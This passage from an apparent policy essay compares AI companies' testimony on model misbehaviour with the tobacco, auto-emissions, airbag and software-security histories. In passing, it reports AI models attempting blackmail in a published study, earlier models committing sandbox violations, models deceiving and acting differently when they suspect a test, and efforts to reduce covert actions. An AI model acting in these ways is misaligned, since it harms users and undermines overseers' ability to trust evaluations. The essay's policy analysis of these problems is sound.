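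*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) provides firmer evidence from an experiment. In late 2021, the researchers worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators, and randomly assigned each legislator one of six messages. Some received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others received expert information with fact sheets. A control group received only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website. The researchers also varied whether the message emphasised economic and geopolitical effects or social and ethical ones.

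The researchers then counted which legislators clicked on the story or fact sheet, and which clicked to register for a webinar on AI or attended it. Legislators who received a story engaged 30% more than the control group, and expert information raised engagement by about as much. Social and ethical themes attracted as much interest as economic ones, regardless of party. Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged much more, and legislators from states that had not yet passed AI laws were also more likely to respond.

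These results suggest that an account of one striking incident can attract as much attention as a technical briefing. Company testimony can contain both, as Clark's did when he described Claude's blackmail attempts. But a click doesn't show agreement, since someone who opposes regulation may read a story about a wrongful arrest as eagerly as someone who supports it. A 30% increase can also be small in absolute terms. If 10% of the control group had responded, for example, 13% of those who received a story would have.

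We can learn even less from the experiment about the effect of a company's words. The emails came from a nonpartisan organisation, but legislators know that OpenAI has a stake in the outcome. They might trust an executive less because of that stake, or listen more closely because the executive knows the models first-hand. The experiment also did not test whether legislators respond differently when a failure is described as an unsolved problem rather than as a company's mistake.

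It also took place about a year before ChatGPT's release, when few legislators had firm views on AI. *How new issues become polarized*, a later project by Schiff that surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states, starts from the concern that the early bipartisanship on AI may not last. A message that once interested both parties equally might now divide them.

Campaign spending makes it even harder to isolate the effect of testimony. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) reported that political groups seeking lighter AI regulation were spending record sums against state candidates who supported tougher rules. Democratic state lawmakers had responded by sharing information about industry lobbying in a private chat. A legislator who softens a bill after a hearing may have found the witness convincing or may be worried about the next election. Researchers could separate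 these motives more easily by giving randomly chosen legislators an account of an incident that blames an unsolved problem in one version and a missing safeguard in the other, and asking which bill they would support.

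## The tobacco comparison: claiming that the science was unsettled

American cigarette makers said for more than forty years that nobody had proved smoking caused lung cancer, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that they had committed fraud. Comparing AI companies with them is therefore a serious accusation. Whether the comparison is fair depends on which question each industry called open and what its executives privately knew.

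### The "Frank Statement" of 1954

In 1953 the presidents of five rival cigarette companies met to plan a joint response to public concern about smoking. They agreed that no company would seek an advantage by suggesting that its cigarettes were less risky than the others', according to the trial judge's findings as set out in the U.S. Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*.

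On 4 January 1954, tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers (text in *Jan. 4, 1954*). The companies wrote that reports of experiments on mice had publicised a "theory" linking smoking with lung cancer, that the disease had many possible causes, and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". They added, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health."

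The tobacco companies also promised to pay for research. A new Tobacco Industry Research Committee would have a respected scientist in charge and an advisory board of scientists with no stake in cigarettes. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* says that John W. Hill, the head of a powerful public relations firm, had convinced the chief executives that it was better to support science than to shun it. The promise made the companies look responsible and gave smokers a reason to wait for the results. A senior Philip Morris executive later explained that the strategy was meant to give smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking".

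Part of the Frank Statement, the tobacco companies' advertisement, was accurate in 1954. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found that the evidence against smoking grew between 1953 and 1964 but that scientists had not yet reached a consensus. The Surgeon General's 1964 report represented that consensus. For ten years, the companies could truthfully say that experts disagreed, but they could not honestly say that they saw no danger themselves, because they had already documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke by the time the advertisement ran. After 1964, the claim that experts disagreed was also false, but the companies kept making it for another three decades.

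### Research chosen by lawyers

The committee, renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, boasted in 1986 that it had spent more than $130 million on independent research and produced nearly 2,600 scientific papers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) draws on historians and medical researchers to describe where the money went. Most of it paid for work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers decided what to fund more often than scientists did, and they refused proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. They looked for projects that might link lung cancer to something else, such as keeping birds as pets.

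Some of the research was good, which made it more useful to the industry. Jurors in a 1990 Mississippi case about harm from cigarettes saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that had received grants. The companies also cited scientists' conclusions without disclosing that they had paid those scientists. The Tobacco Institute, the companies' joint lobbying and publicity body, conceded in an internal document that its position was open to the charge "that we are making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes".

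The industry was also selective about what it told the government. Before the 1964 report, the Surgeon General's committee asked the companies for any relevant information they had. They did not share what they knew about nicotine, and the report barely mentioned it, according to teaching slides from the University of Pittsburgh.

### Seven chief executives under oath

In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies testified before a House subcommittee chaired by Henry Waxman, a California Democrat. The transcript is in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*. William Campbell of Philip Morris told the members that "cigarette smoking is not addictive" and compared nicotine to the caffeine in coffee. James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds asked whether the members would rather fly with a pilot who had just smoked a cigarette or one who had just taken cocaine. He accepted that some smokers found it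 hard to quit, but called smoking habit-forming, like watching television.

By then the executives were relying less on missing evidence than on the meaning of the word "addictive." All seven said under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive (Los Angeles Times, *Tobacco Deal Caught in Snag*). A statement of belief is hard to disprove without records of what the speaker knew, but such records began to leak almost immediately. In 1998, several chief executives told another House committee that nicotine was addictive and that smoking caused health problems such as lung cancer (Nautilus, *The First Time Tobacco Executives Admitted Smoking Is Bad for You*, 2026).

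Access to research was also a central issue at the 1994 hearing. The head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had accused Philip Morris of suppressing a 1983 study of nicotine by one of its scientists. Campbell replied that the scientist had published two papers and five abstracts on related questions, but this did not explain why the 1983 study stayed unpublished. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that, under pressure, the executives agreed to hand over their animal research, notes and internal memoranda. Johnston refused to provide anything "proprietary", and the members threatened him with a subpoena.

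### What the court decided

The Justice Department sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a federal racketeering law. After nine months of evidence, including nearly 14,000 exhibits, Judge Kessler concluded that the companies had knowingly deceived the public. Most of the false statements came from chief executives, vice presidents and heads of research, and she thought it "absurd to believe" that they did not know what their own scientists had found.

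An appeals court upheld her main findings in 2009. The judges held that American law's wide protection for attempts to persuade the government does not cover deliberate falsehoods. They also doubted that a court could establish a company's intent to defraud by combining what different employees knew, though they did not need to settle the point. On that view, it is not enough that someone in the company knew the truth, so a fraud case would be difficult if leaders had not heard what an internal team had noticed, as OpenAI says happened in July 2026.

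The penalties were mild. An appeals court had already ruled out the billions of dollars the government wanted, so Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections and stop using words such as "light", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. The corrections did not start to appear until 2017, the U.S. Department of Justice says. Philip Morris also had to pay $2.75 million because eleven of its senior executives had broken an order to preserve documents, according to the department's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

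### The safer cigarette

The tobacco industry disputed whether smoking caused cancer, while AI companies accept that their models deceive and break rules, and say they do not yet know how to stop it. The closest parallel in the tobacco industry is its attempt to build a less dangerous cigarette.

SourceWatch, a wiki that campaigners use to document corporate influence, says that Liggett began a project to develop a safer cigarette, called XA, in 1968. The company treated tobacco with palladium and magnesium nitrate, which changed how it burned. After spending $14 million, Liggett internally declared the project a success in 1979, but it never sold the cigarette. *Trial May Shed Light On Demise Of 'Safer' Cigarette*, a newspaper report republished by the Media Awareness Project, says that a witness named Meyer was prepared to testify that rival companies had pressured Liggett's lawyer. It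 says the companies feared that selling XA would be "a direct or implied admission that all other cigarettes were unsafe".

This evidence is much weaker than the evidence on cancer. Meyer's account reached the court through his own lawyer and concerned a colleague who had died in 1985. Kessler accepted most of the government's case, but she found that the government had not proved that the companies deliberately chose not to market less hazardous cigarettes. She also found Liggett not liable. Johnston had given Congress a different account in 1994, saying that Reynolds had test-marketed a cigarette with virtually no tar and that opponents of smoking had asked the FDA to ban it.

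Denying that cigarettes were harmful made it hard for tobacco companies to sell a safer one. According to SourceWatch's *Project XA*, Reynolds told the FDA in the late 1980s that it would make no health claims for its Premier cigarette, because the industry's position was that ordinary cigarettes were "not unsafe". AI companies don't have this difficulty, so Anthropic, which did not deny that its earlier models had committed sandbox violations, could present the drop in violations as progress.

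Low-tar cigarettes are a less comfortable parallel. Campbell and Johnston cited falling tar and nicotine levels as evidence of progress, and a testing machine did record lower levels. But the FDA's head argued that smokers could compensate by smoking the weaker brands differently, and Judge Kessler found that the companies had known for decades that these cigarettes did not meaningfully reduce the risk. Alignment scores can mislead in a similar way if a model behaves better when it suspects a test. So far, though, AI developers have published this weakness themselves, whereas Campbell told Congress that the published nicotine figures did not mislead consumers.

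### Where the comparison fails and where it holds

Tobacco companies used doubt to argue that their product might be harmless. Anthropic, by contrast, published its own model's blackmail attempts, and OpenAI released its agents' reasoning during a real attack, so legislators could learn about both without a leak. The equivalent in 1954 would have been a cigarette company announcing the carcinogens it had found in smoke. AI companies following the tobacco example would instead tell legislators that nobody had proved that models deceive people.

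Whether a company expresses doubt about a harm or about its remedy, it can recommend more research while continuing to sell the product, which is the inconsistency Helen Toner described to the Senate in 2024. Admitting a danger is still more useful to legislators than disputing it, as the tobacco companies did in 1954, because a government that knows about a danger can limit exposure to it before anyone finds a cure.

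The tobacco companies' 1953 agreement not to compete on safety has no known counterpart in AI. Anthropic's blackmail study even showed some competitors' models doing far better than its own. METR played down such comparisons in its report on four companies, but it is an outside evaluator and was open about doing this.

Scholars have compared the two industries most directly on research funding. Abdalla and Abdalla examined the websites and CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 33 professors who had written about AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 (58%) had received money directly from large technology companies. Including past jobs and support during graduate study raised the total to 32. The researchers argue that such money can influence which questions academics ask, even if nobody intends it to. They point to instructions to scientists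 to "strike a positive tone" in internal Google documents reported by Reuters, and to Google's habit of citing how many papers it had published on responsible AI. Campbell had also cited a number of papers when defending Philip Morris.

Direct funding was just as common among AI researchers in general. Of the 83 in the same departments whose funding was known, 48 had received it, which is again 58%. The companies may therefore have been funding AI research, with no special interest in ethicists. On the broader measure, the share was higher for ethicists (97%) than for all AI researchers (88%), but the ethics group is small and the funding of another 16 of its members was unknown. Abdalla and Abdalla did not test whether funded professors reached conclusions more favorable to the industry.

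Colleagues who read early drafts objected that peer review would catch any bias. Abdalla and Abdalla reasonably answered that medicine had peer review too and had not considered it a sufficient defence against tobacco money. They concede other weaknesses: the four universities are unusually rich, most people think technology companies have benefited society on the whole, and it is easier to attribute a death to smoking than a social harm to an algorithm. They do not claim that the companies set out to manipulate academics, because no lawsuit has produced the documents that would prove it. They chose the tobacco analogy partly because it provokes a negative reaction, which they hoped would make readers think harder about conflicts of interest. The analogy could also lead readers to assume that the companies intended to manipulate academics, which the researchers say they cannot show.

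Much of the research on misalignment since their 2020 study has come from the developers' own staff. Those researchers state their employer openly, and many of their findings are unflattering to it, so this differs greatly from tobacco companies secretly paying scientists to study pet birds. The remaining concern is what developers leave out, because they decide which experiments on their most advanced models to run and publish, and outsiders often cannot repeat those experiments without the company's permission.

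The resemblance is closer on access to data. Philip Morris invited FDA officials to see its factories and cited the visit as a sign of good faith, but the officials could not learn from a factory tour what the company's scientists had learned about nicotine. The investigators OpenAI invited saw far more, but little about its staff's decisions. OpenAI, like Johnston, withheld some material as commercially sensitive. The tobacco executives promised Congress more of their internal records in 1994 than OpenAI and Anthropic gave House members in August 2026, though this is probably due more to Waxman's power to issue subpoenas than to the companies' characters.

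Voluntary agreements also invite comparison with tobacco. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document written for a large British tobacco company. The document indicates that cigarette makers knew their voluntary marketing codes did not work, and promoted them to prevent binding rules and gain access to governments. The AI companies made a voluntary agreement with President Trump in September 2026. Critics might suspect similar motives, but OpenAI and Anthropic were also seeking binding rules, and nobody has produced a document showing that either company expected the voluntary steps to fail.

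### Records that would make the comparison fit

The strongest evidence against the tobacco companies was the contrast between their private documents and their public statements. The equivalent for AI companies would be internal records showing that executives knew something important that they denied to legislators. An example would be a company telling a committee that no method could prevent a certain kind of deception after its researchers had shown senior managers one that worked. If the managers had shelved the method because it cost too much, or because using it would imply that earlier models were unsafe, the case would resemble the accusation about Liggett's XA, but with better proof. An agreement between developers to keep quiet about differences in their models' safety would resemble the 1953 pact.

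Weaker evidence would support weaker conclusions. If a company's lawyers had stopped researchers from publishing a test result, that would show selective disclosure. It would be deception only if the company's public statements depended on leaving the result out. A warning that never left a junior engineer's team would suggest poor management. Internal messages could also show that executives privately thought the danger much smaller than they told Congress. That would be the opposite of the tobacco companies' deception, and it would support David Sacks's charge of fearmongering.

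AI companies' internal records could also support them if the records match their public statements, as Evan Hubinger's document for his Anthropic colleagues does. However, Hubinger chose to publish that document. The tobacco documents were more revealing because the tobacco companies had tried to keep them secret, and investigators have not yet seen comparable files from any AI developer.

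## The car industry comparison: claiming that the remedy did not exist

Carmakers are a closer comparison for AI developers than cigarette makers are, because they argued more about whether anyone knew how to prevent the harm from their product than about whether it caused any. In the 1960s and early 1970s, they told American governments that they could not yet make cars as clean, or as safe in a crash, as regulators wanted. Some of these statements were accurate, but federal prosecutors also collected evidence that the companies had agreed to hold back the remedy.

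### Joint research on smog

In 1954, as evidence emerged that cars contributed to smog, the Automobile Manufacturers Association formed a committee to direct the industry's research "on a non-competitive basis". A year later its members agreed to share their pollution-control patents without charging one another royalties. James Zeder, a vice president of Chrysler, said companies could sometimes solve a problem of public interest sooner by sharing what they knew. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reports that the federal government encouraged the carmakers to work together.

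There was a sensible case for sharing the work. Cleaner exhaust helps everyone, but it adds to the price of a car without making it drive any better, so a company that develops a device alone may spend the money and sell no more cars. Sharing the work lowers the cost, but it also removes the main reason to hurry, because no company can gain an advantage by finishing first.

In a confidential memorandum, Justice Department prosecutors made a more serious accusation. They argued from company documents and grand jury testimony that the carmakers had also agreed to install new devices only on a common date. The memorandum appeared in the Congressional Record in 1971, and the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) reprints it.

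One such device was a simple valve long used to keep dirt out of military engines. In 1959 General Motors found that it also cut emissions from the crankcase, the housing around the crankshaft. Experts thought the crankcase produced about a quarter of a car's pollution. General Motors could have fitted the valve before its rivals, but the companies extended their patent agreement to cover it and introduced it together, on 1961 models in California. Internal letters indicated that General Motors and Ford could have fitted it nationwide on 1962 models, but the industry waited until the 1963 models and then acted only under pressure from public officials.

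A California law then forced the carmakers to act. Once a state board had approved two exhaust-control devices, carmakers had to fit such equipment to new cars sold in the state from the following year. In early 1964 the board was testing four devices, and the carmakers expected it to approve at least two from outside firms. On 10 March their association said its members aimed to meet the state's exhaust limits with their 1967 models. The board approved outside firms' devices on 17 June. On 13 August the carmakers announced that they would fit their own systems to the 1966 models, a year earlier than they had said in March.

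Ford could move this quickly because it had been preparing for the 1966 models while publicly aiming for 1967. An internal Ford document recommended that "the 1967 goal remain our public posture". Chrysler was further ahead. In early 1964 it began delivering about 1,000 cars to Los Angeles County with a package of engine changes that reduced exhaust pollution. A Du Pont researcher had earlier asked Chrysler's chief smog engineer why the company did not seek California's approval by itself. According to the researcher, the engineer answered that the rest of the industry would severely chastise Chrysler.

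Such an agreement can make the claim that a problem is unsolved look truer than it is. If every company waits for the others, each can accurately tell legislators that nobody in the industry sells a cleaner car, and legislators cannot point to a rival's car as proof that one is possible.

These were the prosecutors' allegations, and no court ruled on whether they were true. A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without returning an indictment, as the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California noted in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The Justice Department brought a civil antitrust case in January 1969, and the companies settled that autumn without admitting liability. The settlement barred them from sharing confidential emission technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's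 *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). In private lawsuits over the same conduct, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs conceded that they did not need to prove any specific delay, so those cases did not establish how much time the public had lost.

The evidence is stronger than the lack of a verdict suggests. Ford's document gives a private date that differs from the public one, and investigators have found nothing like it in an AI company's files. The carmakers also changed their timetable publicly in 1964. The change shows that they could act a year sooner once the law required it, though it does not prove a conspiracy, since a company may announce a cautious date because it doubts that a device is ready for mass production.

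### The demand for a 90% cut

Before 1970, federal law tied exhaust limits to what existing technology could achieve, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The health secretary complained to Congress in 1967 that progress had "tended to meander along" until regulation sped it up. On 31 December 1970 Congress reversed the approach by requiring 1975 models to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed. This was a technology-forcing standard, a legal requirement that industry cannot yet meet but must meet by a deadline.

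Congress also provided what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". A company could ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the limits for one year if it had tried in good faith to meet them and the technology was still not available. Ford, General Motors, Chrysler, International Harvester and Volvo applied in the spring of 1972. Legislators were losing patience with claims that the technology was not available. At a U.S. Senate hearing with executives from the three largest carmakers, one senator said the committee had heard enough of "what can't be done to clean up the air".

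Test results supported the carmakers' claim. Of the about 500 cars that they and their suppliers had tested, only one had met both limits, and none had covered 50,000 miles, the distance over which the law required a car to stay within them. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked for an independent opinion, concluded that the necessary technology was not yet available, although it thought the larger companies might meet the limits under certain conditions. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, nevertheless refused all five applications in May 1972 because he predicted that the companies could improve their catalytic converters in time. A converter uses a catalyst, such as platinum, to turn pollutants in the exhaust into less harmful gases.

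In February 1973 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent his decision back. The judges rejected the carmakers' argument that "available" meant available on the day they applied. They accepted that a regulator could predict progress, but wanted evidence that the prediction was reliable. To estimate a car's emissions at 50,000 miles, the EPA had multiplied its emissions at 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor. For hydrocarbons from Ford's cars it used 0.80, which implied that the cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy used 2.5. If a car emitted 0.3 grams per mile at 4,000 miles, the EPA's factor would put it at 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles, an easy pass. The academy's factor would put it at 0.75, well over the limit.

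The judges also compared the harm that each possible mistake could do. They thought a needless one-year delay would do little environmental damage, while holding companies to limits they could not meet might disrupt an industry on which about one in seven American jobs depended. They also saw a danger for Ford, which appeared to be ahead of General Motors. If the EPA insisted on the limits and then relaxed them at the last minute because General Motors had failed to meet them, Ford would already have equipped its factories to build cleaner cars that cost more and drove worse.

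On 11 April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the one-year suspension but set interim limits. All the carmakers had told him that converters were not ready to meet the original limits, and Chrysler warned that many would fail in customers' cars. But Ford and General Motors thought they could introduce some converters in 1975. Ruckelshaus therefore set stricter limits for California, which was about a tenth of the market. He judged that these would require a converter on every new passenger car sold there.

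| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| National limits, 1974 models | 3.0 | 28 |
| Interim national limits, 1975 models | 1.5 | 15 |
| Interim California limits, 1975 models | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Original limits for 1975 models | 0.41 | 3.4 |

Even the relaxed national limits were about half those for 1974 and 83% below the level of cars without controls. Most new American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters. Honda met the original 1975 limits without one. Its CVCC engine ignited a small pocket of rich fuel mixture, which then ignited a leaner one. In the early 1960s a Ford engineering executive had predicted that a stratified charge engine, which worked on a similar principle, might be ready before 1965, according to the Justice Department memorandum. None of the major American companies had put one into production.

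Congress later postponed the original limits again. The hydrocarbon limit took effect with 1980 models and the carbon monoxide limit with 1981 models, so the industry took about ten years to do what Congress had wanted in four. The carmakers were right that they could not meet the first deadline with every car. Ruckelshaus accepted that conventional engines would have to make up most of the 1975 market, whatever Honda could do with a new design. But saying that they could not fix every car by 1975 is a much narrower claim than saying that the remedy did not exist, and a legislator who heard the broader claim would have had less reason to set any deadline.

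### From blaming drivers to changing cars

For decades carmakers and official safety campaigns blamed crashes mainly on drivers, so the industry's critics first had to shift attention to the cars. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader argued that manufacturers could make cars much less dangerous but had put styling first. Congress came to a similar view. A later federal decision, *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, lists the companies' preference for cosmetic design over safety among the reasons for the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966.

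Engineers had begun to distinguish the crash from the "second collision", in which the people inside hit the steering wheel, dashboard or windscreen. A designer can reduce the harm from the second collision without preventing the crash. Similarly, safeguards can reduce the harm from a misaligned AI model without correcting the misalignment.

In 1967 the government required seat belts, under a rule called Standard 208, but only 20 to 30% of occupants used lap belts, and at most 5% used a lap belt together with a shoulder belt. Regulators therefore turned to "passive" protection, which works without any action by the occupant. The main example was the airbag, which inflates when a sensor detects a crash and then deflates, all in under half a second. In 1969 the government proposed requiring airbags by January 1972. After several revisions, the rule required passive protection for everyone in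 the car by August 1975.

Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and a group of importers challenged it, arguing that the government could require only devices already developed enough to install. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected this argument in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972). It reasoned that under the companies' reading, the government could never require an improvement until manufacturers had chosen to make it themselves, as had been the case before 1966. The government could therefore set standards that companies could meet only by spending more on safety research. It could not demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business, and it should reconsider a deadline if the technology turned out to need more time.

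The companies won on a different point, that the specification for the test dummy was too loose. The 1966 act required every safety standard to be "stated in objective terms", and the government planned to judge cars by crashing them at 30 miles per hour and measuring the forces on dummies inside. But the dummy's neck could be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the force on the head, and its chest could also vary. Two dummies that both met the specification could give different results in the same car.

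The judges used "objective" to mean that a test must give identical results under identical conditions, follow a rational procedure, and rely on instruments instead of people's opinions. The government had promised not to penalise a company that passed its own test if differences between dummies explained why it had failed the government's test. The judges called this promise "illusory" because officials would still have to decide what had caused the difference. They held that the government could require a company to invent a safety device, but not to invent at the same time "a testing device by which the safety device is to be measured". They ordered the government to specify a better dummy and to delay the rule until a reasonable time afterwards.

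Judge William Miller dissented on this part. He thought "objective" meant only that someone could measure the result, and that the government could make the industry help develop the test along with the device. He feared that the ruling would postpone a life-saving technology indefinitely. His colleagues had the better argument about fairness, because a manufacturer faced substantial penalties for failing a test whose result might depend on the dummy. But a better test was nearly within reach. General Motors had already suggested improvements to the specification, and the government had kept the old one because it was the best available.

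Miller was right to worry about the delay, though most of it had other causes. While passive protection was still optional, most carmakers chose a system that stopped the engine from starting until front-seat occupants had fastened their belts. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned the government from requiring it. Two years later the transportation secretary found passive protection feasible but suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist it. His successor restored the requirement in 1977, when the government estimated that passive protection could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

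The Reagan administration cancelled the rule in 1981. By then carmakers planned to fit 99% of new cars with automatic seat belts, most of which people could easily and permanently detach, so the government doubted that the rule would save many lives. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the government had acted arbitrarily because it had not considered requiring airbags instead. The Court added that a regulator may act on uncertainty but cannot justify its decision merely by citing "substantial uncertainty".

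A new rule phased in passive protection over four years from September 1986, according to the Department of Justice. It took full effect about twenty years after the first proposal. For much of that time the technology worked, and the obstacles were cost, public opinion and changes of government. According to the Climate Change and Public Health Law Site, most newer cars had airbags by 1997, and airbags killed some older people and children but saved many more.

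### Which conditions hold for deceptive AI

Congress could order a 90% cut in exhaust because engineers could already measure exhaust in grams per mile, long before they had a converter that would last. There is no agreed measure of deception, and evaluation awareness weakens existing tests. If Congress wrote an AI law with the wording of the 1966 act, the Sixth Circuit's reading of that act would be a serious obstacle to any limit on how often a model may deceive. Congress could choose other wording, but the judges' reason would still apply to any law with penalties, because a company cannot know whether it complies if two competent testers can get opposite results.

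The obstacle is smaller for safeguards, because an inspector can check whether a company monitored all of its internal tests without first deciding whether a model was being deceptive.

Regulators in 1972 also had some evidence that a remedy was within reach, since one test car had met both limits and many companies were improving the technology. AI developers have no prototype of a model that never deceives, so a deadline for zero deception might be the kind of impossible demand that the Sixth Circuit ruled out. A deadline for making deception rarer would be closer to the Clean Air Act. OpenAI and Apollo Research have already made covert actions much rarer in their tests. However, the D.C. Circuit would want to know how well such a result predicts behaviour after release, just as it asked how a converter would perform after 50,000 miles.

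Other parts of the comparison fit AI better. As in the car industry, a few large companies dominate the most advanced work and can afford to spend more on safety, but competition gives them a reason not to act alone. A Ford engineering executive reportedly told an outside inventor's employee in 1963 that if General Motors and Chrysler did not control their exhaust, "we can do nothing and be competitive". AI developers have given a similar reason for wanting common rules, though they have done so publicly.

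California's two-device law depended on outside firms that could build a device and prove it on an ordinary car. Outsiders can test AI models once companies release them, but they need a developer's permission to work on its most advanced internal models. A rival developer is better placed than an outsider to show that a safeguard works. A law modelled on California's could therefore require a safeguard across the industry once two developers had demonstrated it, which would make it harder for the others to claim that the safeguard was impossible.

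The slipped deadlines are a bigger problem for AI than they were for cars. Carmakers still sold much the same engines ten years after Congress set the limits, whereas an AI developer may replace a model within months. Legislators would therefore have to write a standard for systems that do not exist yet. The D.C. Circuit also favoured a delay because it expected a year of extra pollution to do modest harm. If releasing an AI system too early could cause a catastrophe, the same reasoning would favour holding it back until the company had met the standard. For less severe failures, such as a chatbot's false statements, the judges' preference for flexible deadlines is easier to defend.

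AI companies have also asked to work together, and OpenAI has discussed a pause with other developers. Unlike the carmakers' alleged delay of the remedy, a pause would delay the product itself. No evidence has emerged that AI developers have agreed to hold back a safeguard, and joint papers such as the one on chain-of-thought monitoring make methods available to everyone. The 1969 settlement still suggests that legislators should ask whether a joint programme stops any member from adopting or announcing a safeguard before the others, and whether it commits members to telling regulators the same thing.

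## The software security comparison: claiming that flaws are inevitable

Carmakers told Congress that they needed more time, while software companies have argued that no amount of time would produce a complex program without flaws. Software companies are largely right, but for decades they have avoided paying for most of the damage caused by flaws in their software.

A large program can run in far more ways than anyone can test. Fifty on-off settings have about a quadrillion possible combinations, and a computer checking a million per second would need more than 35 years to finish. Mathematical proof can rule out only the kinds of error that somebody has thought to specify. Attackers make this worse by searching for the rare combination that fails.

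Software companies wrote their contracts with this fact in mind. American sales law normally implies a promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, but a seller can withdraw the promise by selling them "as is". Software licences routinely do this, and many also cap damages at the price of the licence. In 2000 the Washington Supreme Court enforced such a cap against Mortenson, a construction company whose bidding software had produced a bid $1.95 million too low. The software's maker had already found the bug and sent a corrected version to some other customers.

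The licence protected the maker more than the argument about inevitable flaws could justify. If nobody can find every flaw, it may be unfair to punish a company for one it missed after a careful search. But the argument does not excuse a company that found a flaw and failed to warn its customers.

### What the L0pht hackers told the Senate

On 19 May 1998, seven members of L0pht, a hacker group from Cambridge, Massachusetts, testified before the Senate under names such as Mudge and Space Rogue. They said they could make the internet unusable for the whole country within 30 minutes. The Washington Post's *These hackers warned the Internet would become a security disaster. Nobody listened* (2015) summarised their complaint that software companies had no reason to care about security because "failure costs them nothing".

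*Weak Computer Security in Government* (1998), the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's transcript, shows that these critics accepted the industry's main premise. Senator John Glenn asked Peter Neumann, a computer scientist who testified before the hackers did, how to make the Pentagon's computers absolutely secure. "You cannot," Neumann answered. Space Rogue agreed that nobody could design a foolproof system but did not think that should be the goal. He wanted systems that were very hard to break into, and a plan for recovering when someone did.

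They then described flaws that companies could have avoided. Mudge said a first-year student could spot buffer overflows, a common error in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold. Another hacker, Weld Pond, said some companies wrote a fix but gave it only to customers who complained, as Mortenson's supplier had done. He compared these companies with Kryptonite, a bicycle lock maker that offered up to $1,000 to customers whose locked bicycles were stolen. Mudge added that Kryptonite knew thieves could break or pick its locks. A company can therefore admit that its product will sometimes fail and still compensate customers when it does.

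Senator Joseph Lieberman asked whether the industry could supply the answers but lacked a financial incentive, or whether nobody had the answers yet. Neumann's reply was a mixture of the two. He said that total security would always be impossible, but that several companies already sold products that dealt with part of the problem.

The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee (1998) later summarised the testimony as blaming poor security on manufacturers' lack of liability. That summary fits the hackers' testimony better than Neumann's. He called liability "a real double-edged sword" because people may refuse to admit a problem if they would then have to fix it. An Air Force colonel had once told him that the Air Force had no computer security problem, since admitting to one would get the colonel into trouble.

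Lieberman also suggested a law that would push the technology to improve, as pollution limits had done for cars. Neumann urged caution. Government buyers already relied on a Defense Department standard, the Orange Book, which had not kept up with computer networks and largely ignored reliability. Agencies bought systems that met one of its levels but that he considered nowhere near adequate. A standard for deceptive AI could fail in the same way if buyers treated passing it as proof of safety.

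The committee's chairman, Fred Thompson, compared software executives with those in the car and tobacco industries who had "kept their heads in the sand". No software company testified that day.

### The Microsoft breach and the review board

The companies did testify after later failures. In February 2021 senators questioned SolarWinds, whose network-management software Russian hackers had secretly altered. Up to 18,000 customers had installed the altered version. The company's new chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, told the senators that other software makers were exposed to the same kind of attack, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, estimated that at least a thousand skilled engineers had worked on the attack. At a House hearing three days later, members asked about a password, "solarwinds123", that a researcher had found exposed online. The company's former chief executive blamed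 an intern. Nobody has shown that the hackers used this password, but SolarWinds could have chosen a stronger one without any advance in computer science.

Congress had to assess such claims in a few hours of questioning. After a 2023 breach at Microsoft, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and private experts, spent seven months on the same task and published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

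Microsoft's email service admits users who present a digital pass signed with one of Microsoft's secret keys. Hackers linked to the Chinese government obtained a key from 2016 and used it to forge passes. They read mail at 22 organisations and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The key should have opened only consumer accounts, but a previously unknown flaw made it work on business and government accounts too.

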